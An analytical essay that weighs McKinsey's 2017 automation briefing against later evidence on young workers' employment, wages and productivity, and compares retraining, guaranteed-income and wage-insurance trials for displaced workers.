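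Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing their revised study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describe the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused. When they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, they found an employment gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers. The gap halved when they controlled for the share of people in each occupation with a degree. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was about 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs, in which case controlling for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

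Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. They measured how employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, changed for 22- to 24-year-olds compared with 35- to 44-year-olds. By the end of 2025, the young had lost about 16 percent on this measure. The same comparison showed losses of about 15 percent during and after the 2001 recession, and about 18 percent during and after the 2008–2009 recession. Exposed industries therefore seem to hire fewer young people in downturns even without generative AI.

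The recent episode, however, differs from the earlier ones in two ways. Exposed industries also lost older workers in the earlier episodes, but this time employment of older workers there held steady or rose slightly. The recent losses also occurred without the recession that normally accompanies them. That makes the AI explanation more plausible, but the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 could also explain the losses. Results from a second public source, a household survey, nearly disappear under a different method of calculation. Studies that observe which firms adopted AI are also inconclusive. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at adopting firms and another, from Denmark, that found no such decline.

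AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. The briefing did not prepare readers for this, because it describes workers who lose a job and need help finding another. Graduates who can't find a first job have no old job to retrain from and often don't qualify for unemployment insurance. Layoffs may still harm older workers more. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

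### Pay and productivity

The forecast of wage polarization has not come true so far, and for several years the gap between high and low pay in the US narrowed. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that wages at the bottom of the US scale grew much faster than wages at the top after 2020, which undid roughly a third of the increase in the gap since 1980. They credit a tight labor market, in which restaurant and warehouse workers could easily leave for a better-paid job. But by 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed lower-paid workers getting smaller raises than higher-paid ones.

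The mix of jobs also seems to have only partly matched the briefing's forecast of polarization, in which both low-paid and high-paid work would grow as a share of employment. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2024) that well-paid professional work in the United States had kept expanding, but low-paid service work had stopped growing as a share of employment.

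Average pay is under pressure, as the briefing said it would be, but automation is not the obvious cause. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy less. A single year of high inflation is little evidence of how automation affects pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for an effect of AI on base pay and found that firms had instead changed the number of people they employed.

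US productivity growth has come close to the 2 percent a year that the briefing described as possible for the United States and Europe. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in private nonfarm businesses grew by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Much of that improvement came before most firms used AI. Productivity growth in the euro area stayed well below 1 percent a year.

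AI's contribution to productivity is still hard to find. Goldman's economists, cited by Lichtenberg, estimate that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. But that figure measures spending on AI, not output per worker. Manyika told Platformer that the economy as a whole had yet to see the productivity gains he hoped for.

### Manyika's bet

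Manyika still defends the framework of MGI's December 2017 report, in which some jobs disappear, some grow and many more change. He set it out for Time in 2022, and in the 2026 interview he called it "still correct". He accepts that machines can now do many more tasks than in 2017, but says they could do at least 90 percent of the tasks in under 10 percent of occupations, about the same share as then.

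He attributes this to the way tasks in a job depend on one another. Software might write an insurance decision in seconds, but if a person still has to inspect the damaged car, the claim has to wait for the inspection. He also argues that demand matters as much as technology. People want far more software than programmers have been able to write, so cheaper programming may not mean fewer programmers. Jobs will probably fall in fields where demand is limited.

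The best-known forecast on the other side comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. When Platformer's Casey Newton asked Manyika about Amodei's prediction of very high unemployment, Manyika offered to bet against it. He said some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone in two years, and that the two years were now up.

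That is a fair answer to anyone who made such a prediction, but Amodei's was specifically about entry-level office work, was only a year old when Manyika spoke, and runs to 2030. The evidence on young workers fits the direction of Amodei's forecast, though the losses are much smaller than he predicted and unemployment has not risen with them. Both men work for companies that sell AI, and it isn't clear which forecast helps those companies more.

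Manyika was less convincing on the payroll study. He said that the sharp fall in entry-level hiring began around October 2022, before ChatGPT, and that interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic explained most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed and less exposed occupations diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 the exposed ones were back at about their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. That timing counts against interest rates as the whole explanation, though it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

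### Can anything prove the scenarios wrong?

MGI's scenarios run to 2030, and much of the displacement may come late. In Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns. The United States has had no recession since generative AI arrived, so we would expect little displacement up to 2026 whether companies are waiting for a downturn or AI never displaces many people.

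The pandemic also makes the earlier years hard to use as evidence. US unemployment jumped to almost 15 percent in April 2020, and within two years employers were complaining of labor shortages. Those shocks were far larger than any plausible effect of automation over the same period, and they changed where people work, when they retire and what low-paid jobs pay.

The briefing's range for displacement, from almost none to 30 percent, is so wide that nearly any outcome falls within it. Its midpoint for rich countries such as the United States is 20 to 25 percent of the workforce, or 33 million to 42 million American workers by 2030. Goldman's 208,000 layoffs are well under 1 percent of that, but MGI was counting automated hours, not layoffs, and no statistical agency collects that number. The "lost, gained, changed" framework is even harder to disprove, because all three things happen in any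 economy in any decade. Manyika himself says the real debate is about the mix of the three.

The briefing was wrong in important respects about which work would be hardest to automate, and its forecast for wages and the job mix has so far done poorly. Its central claim, that there will be enough work, is harder to judge. Low unemployment in 2026 is weak support for it, because machines may have displaced too few people to test whether new jobs appear for them. The next recession would be a better test. If companies automate heavily during it and unemployment still returns to around 4 percent within a few years, that would be stronger evidence for the claim. If output recovers but employment does not, the central claim will have been wrong, even if the briefing's ranges allowed for that outcome.

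## What trials show about retraining, cash and help for displaced workers

Three of the briefing's ten priorities concern training, income, and help between jobs. A government can give these to some people and not to others, so researchers can learn whether they work before 2030 by comparing people who got them with similar people who did not.

### Ordinary retraining and training for one industry

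The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) relies on retraining more than on any other remedy, and calls it "an imperative" at the end of its briefing. Yet MGI had admitted in its December 2017 report that there were few examples of countries retraining midcareer workers in large numbers.

The United States has tried for decades to retrain displaced workers, mostly with poor results. Its main program now runs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. According to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), about 200,000 people a year receive a training voucher, at a total cost of $500 million, or an average of $2,500 each. They choose from more than 75,000 courses, with no comparable data on how earlier students fared.

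The research firm Mathematica ran a trial of the program that preceded WIOA. Between 2011 and 2013, it randomly divided nearly 36,000 job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, another could also see a counselor, and the third could also get money for training. Over the next two and a half years, access to a counselor raised earnings, but the offer of training money added nothing. The trial's main weakness is that many people who did not get the money trained anyway, so the groups differed less in training than intended.

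Jacobs and Canedy studied whether WIOA moves people out of work that machines can do, a question closer to MGI's concerns. They analyzed 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and scored how each person's pay and share of routine work had changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the best possible result. The average score was 0.05, and nearly all of it came from pay. About 27 percent of people returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Apprenticeships had the best results, but very few people got one.

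This is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks. Only about 5 percent of the participants received any training, and most of the others just had help finding a job. There was also no comparison group. Jacobs and Canedy give detailed statistics for a random tenth of the records, in which only about 23,000 people, or one in a hundred, had enough data for a score. People who were still out of work afterward have no score, which makes the program look better than it was.

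Programs that train people for jobs in one industry have done much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants in all. In a typical program, a community organization identifies well-paid jobs that local employers need to fill, in fields such as healthcare or information technology. It trains people for those jobs, helps them earn a recognized certificate, introduces them to employers, and stays in touch after they start work. The comparison group was made up of qualified applicants who lost the lottery for program places but were free to train elsewhere.

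| Evaluation | Participants | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest earnings gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults in three programs | Weeks to months | 29% | No later data |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults at four providers | 2–32 weeks | 14% | 12% (years 6–7) |
| Year Up | Ages 18–24, with a high school degree | Six months, then a six-month internship | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
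| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio | One to three years at a community college | Slight loss, as most were still studying | 15% (year 11) |

The gains came mainly from better jobs rather than higher employment. Eighteen months after the lottery, 46 percent of Year Up's participants had a job that paid at least $15 an hour, compared with 15 percent of the comparison group. Per Scholas, a New York organization that teaches IT skills, spent about $4,500 more per person than was spent on services for the comparison group, and its participants earned almost $29,000 more over five years. But St. Nick's Alliance, which followed the same WorkAdvance model in the same city, had little effect on earnings.

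Everyone in these trials was screened before the lottery that assigned places. WorkAdvance providers required applicants to have a certain level of reading and mathematics and to attend interviews, which tended to remove the less motivated. Screening before the lottery does not bias the results, but it limits the people to whom they apply. None of the four programs was designed for someone like a 50-year-old payroll clerk who has been out of school for thirty years.

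Some of the gains may also come at the expense of other people who wanted the same jobs. Katz and colleagues think the programs limit this problem by choosing fields where demand is strong. They cite a French experiment with job-search help, in which participants took jobs from others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. MGI expects millions of Americans to need a new occupation, and a program that succeeds by choosing its students and vacancies carefully could lose both advantages if it had to take all of them.

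Better evidence on midcareer workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Government investigators decided which layoffs qualified, and some were stricter than others. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman used these differences in strictness to compare workers who got into the program with similar workers who did not. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer benefits.

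### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and two other economists later used WIOA records from 2012 to 2023 to match about 108,000 cases of training with similar people who had received only job-search help (*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, 2025). They matched on former occupation, age, education and location, among other things. Among workers exposed to AI, the most common occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The least exposed were mostly manual workers such as movers and packagers, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025).

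In the first three quarters after the program, trainees from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, a gain of roughly 14 percent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees who aimed for "AI-intensive" work gained only about $1,040 a quarter. That label is misleading because in this study it means an occupation whose tasks a machine could do, so training for another clerical job can count as a move into AI. The smaller gain therefore may not count against the common advice to acquire technological skills.

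In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations.

These results are encouraging, but the training was not randomly assigned. Caseworkers decided who got it and may have picked people who would have done well anyway. The 2025 analysis also covers only people with earnings in every quarter before and after the program, and only 22 percent of the training records had complete occupation codes. Jacobs and Canedy used the same government records and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because most of the people they studied never received training.

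The largest gains came when employers were badly short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate helps most when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, the same courses may help less in late 2026, when US hiring has stalled. However, in an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, David Card and colleagues found evidence that effects are larger when unemployment is high.

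### Cash payments

The briefing suggested testing universal basic income, and researchers have since done so on a small scale. OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose funders include Sam Altman of OpenAI, gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 people, chosen in the same lottery, got $50 a month.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They used more of the freed time for leisure than for anything else. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, and no clear increase in education except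 perhaps among the youngest.

A German trial had a different result. From June 2021 to May 2024, the association Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month, and the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with about 1,580 similar people who did not get the money. All were aged 21 to 40 at the start, lived alone and had low to middle incomes. In the results, published in 2025, both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. The recipients saved more and were more satisfied with their lives.

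However, the German trial had so few recipients that it could easily have missed a small change in working hours. If weekly hours typically vary by about ten from person to person, the margin of error is nearly two hours in either direction, so the trial could have missed a fall as large as the American one.

Neither trial was aimed at people who had lost their jobs. Finland's government came closer in 2017 and 2018, when it gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep it if they found work. Over a year, they worked about six days more than people on ordinary unemployment benefits. The government changed the benefit rules partway through, which makes even this small difference hard to interpret.

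None of these trials can show what would happen if everyone received the money. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collects. A national scheme would need higher taxes, which would also affect how much people work, but donors paid for most of the American trial, so its participants didn't face those taxes. The 1,000 people in two states were also too few to change wages or prices. If millions of people left low-paid jobs, employers might have to raise wages, and if every tenant in a city had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more. People also have a good reason to keep their jobs when they know the payments will stop after three years.

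The effect on work may also matter less in the briefing's scenario, where automation has greatly reduced employment. If there are too few jobs, some people choosing to work an hour less does little harm.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to people aged 50 and over. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive half the gap, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000. Because workers receive the payments only after finding a job, wage insurance encourages a quick return to work, unlike unemployment benefits, which normally stop at that point.

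Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 workers who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared workers just over 50 with workers just under 50. Because the rules for disability benefits also change at about that age, they made the same comparison at firms whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted that difference from the first.

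Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they spent almost four fewer months out of work and earned about $18,000 more, a gain of 26 percent, not counting the payments. The extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost of the program.

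Few labor market programs pay for themselves, and wage insurance may have appeared to partly because of the comparison group. Workers under 50 could get TAA's extended benefits only if they enrolled in training, which can delay a return to work. Hyman and colleagues checked this with a model of job search and concluded that the generosity of those benefits did not drive their results. But an earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and TAA's training may have similar effects in the long run.

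In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same three economists warn that a larger program might also lead firms to offer lower wages, because they would know the government replaces part of workers' lost pay. Under TAA, fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed for unemployment benefits were eligible, so firms had no reason to do this. A program's rules also affect its results. A Canadian trial replaced 75 percent of lost pay but had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

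Wage insurance also does little to bring about the transitions MGI had in mind. Eligible workers returned to work sooner, but they were no more likely than others to switch industries. It would also miss many of the people AI may affect. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure, and a programmer whose salary drops from $140,000 to $90,000 would earn too much to qualify under the TAA rules.

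### What governments did

The United States closed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to new applicants on 1 July 2022, four years after the briefing. A 2015 law had set the end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Workers already enrolled could keep their benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor may not accept or decide new petitions "until further notice", but people have continued to send them. In March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were pending, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). The Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from March, would revive the program.

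TAA served few people but spent a lot on each. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 people, more than $20,000 each, about eight times the value of a typical WIOA voucher. It covered only jobs lost to trade, so it would not have helped a worker who lost a job to software alone.

The briefing criticized a two-decade fall in training spending across the OECD, and spending has not clearly recovered since. According to OECD statistics, member governments spent an average of roughly 0.1 percent of GDP on training programs both before and after the pandemic. The United States spends about 0.03 percent. These figures mainly cover programs for people who are unemployed or at risk of losing their jobs, so they exclude some government support for training. In 2019 Germany began to subsidize training for employees whose work technology could replace. In 2024 Singapore gave every citizen aged 40 and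 over a credit of S$4,000 for courses.

In 2025 the US Congress extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. Pell Grants cost about $25 billion a year, so spending just 2 percent of that on short courses would match everything WIOA spends on vouchers. Congress required that at least 70 percent of students finish a course and 70 percent find a job. These rules should exclude the worst courses, but they do not provide the close contact with employers or the personal support that the successful sectoral programs had.

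### Growth, business dynamism and public investment

Trials of this kind cannot test the briefing's priorities on growth, business dynamism and public investment. Researchers can assign places on a course by lottery, but they can't assign economic growth that way, because it results from many policies and from luck. A new competition law or tax rule usually applies to every firm at once, which leaves no comparison group. Comparing countries does not help much, because those that grow quickly differ from the others in too many ways.

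Economists have come closest with public investment. After the 2009 US stimulus, several compared states that received more federal money for reasons unrelated to the recession, such as old highway funding formulas, with states that received less. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich reviewed these studies in 2019 and estimated that $100,000 of spending kept about two more people in work for a year.

That estimate measures only differences between states. All states share the same interest rates and federal debt, so the effect on the whole country could be larger or smaller. The spending also came during a deep recession, when many construction workers were out of work. If a government paid for solar panels while electricians were scarce, the spending might mostly move electricians from one job to another.
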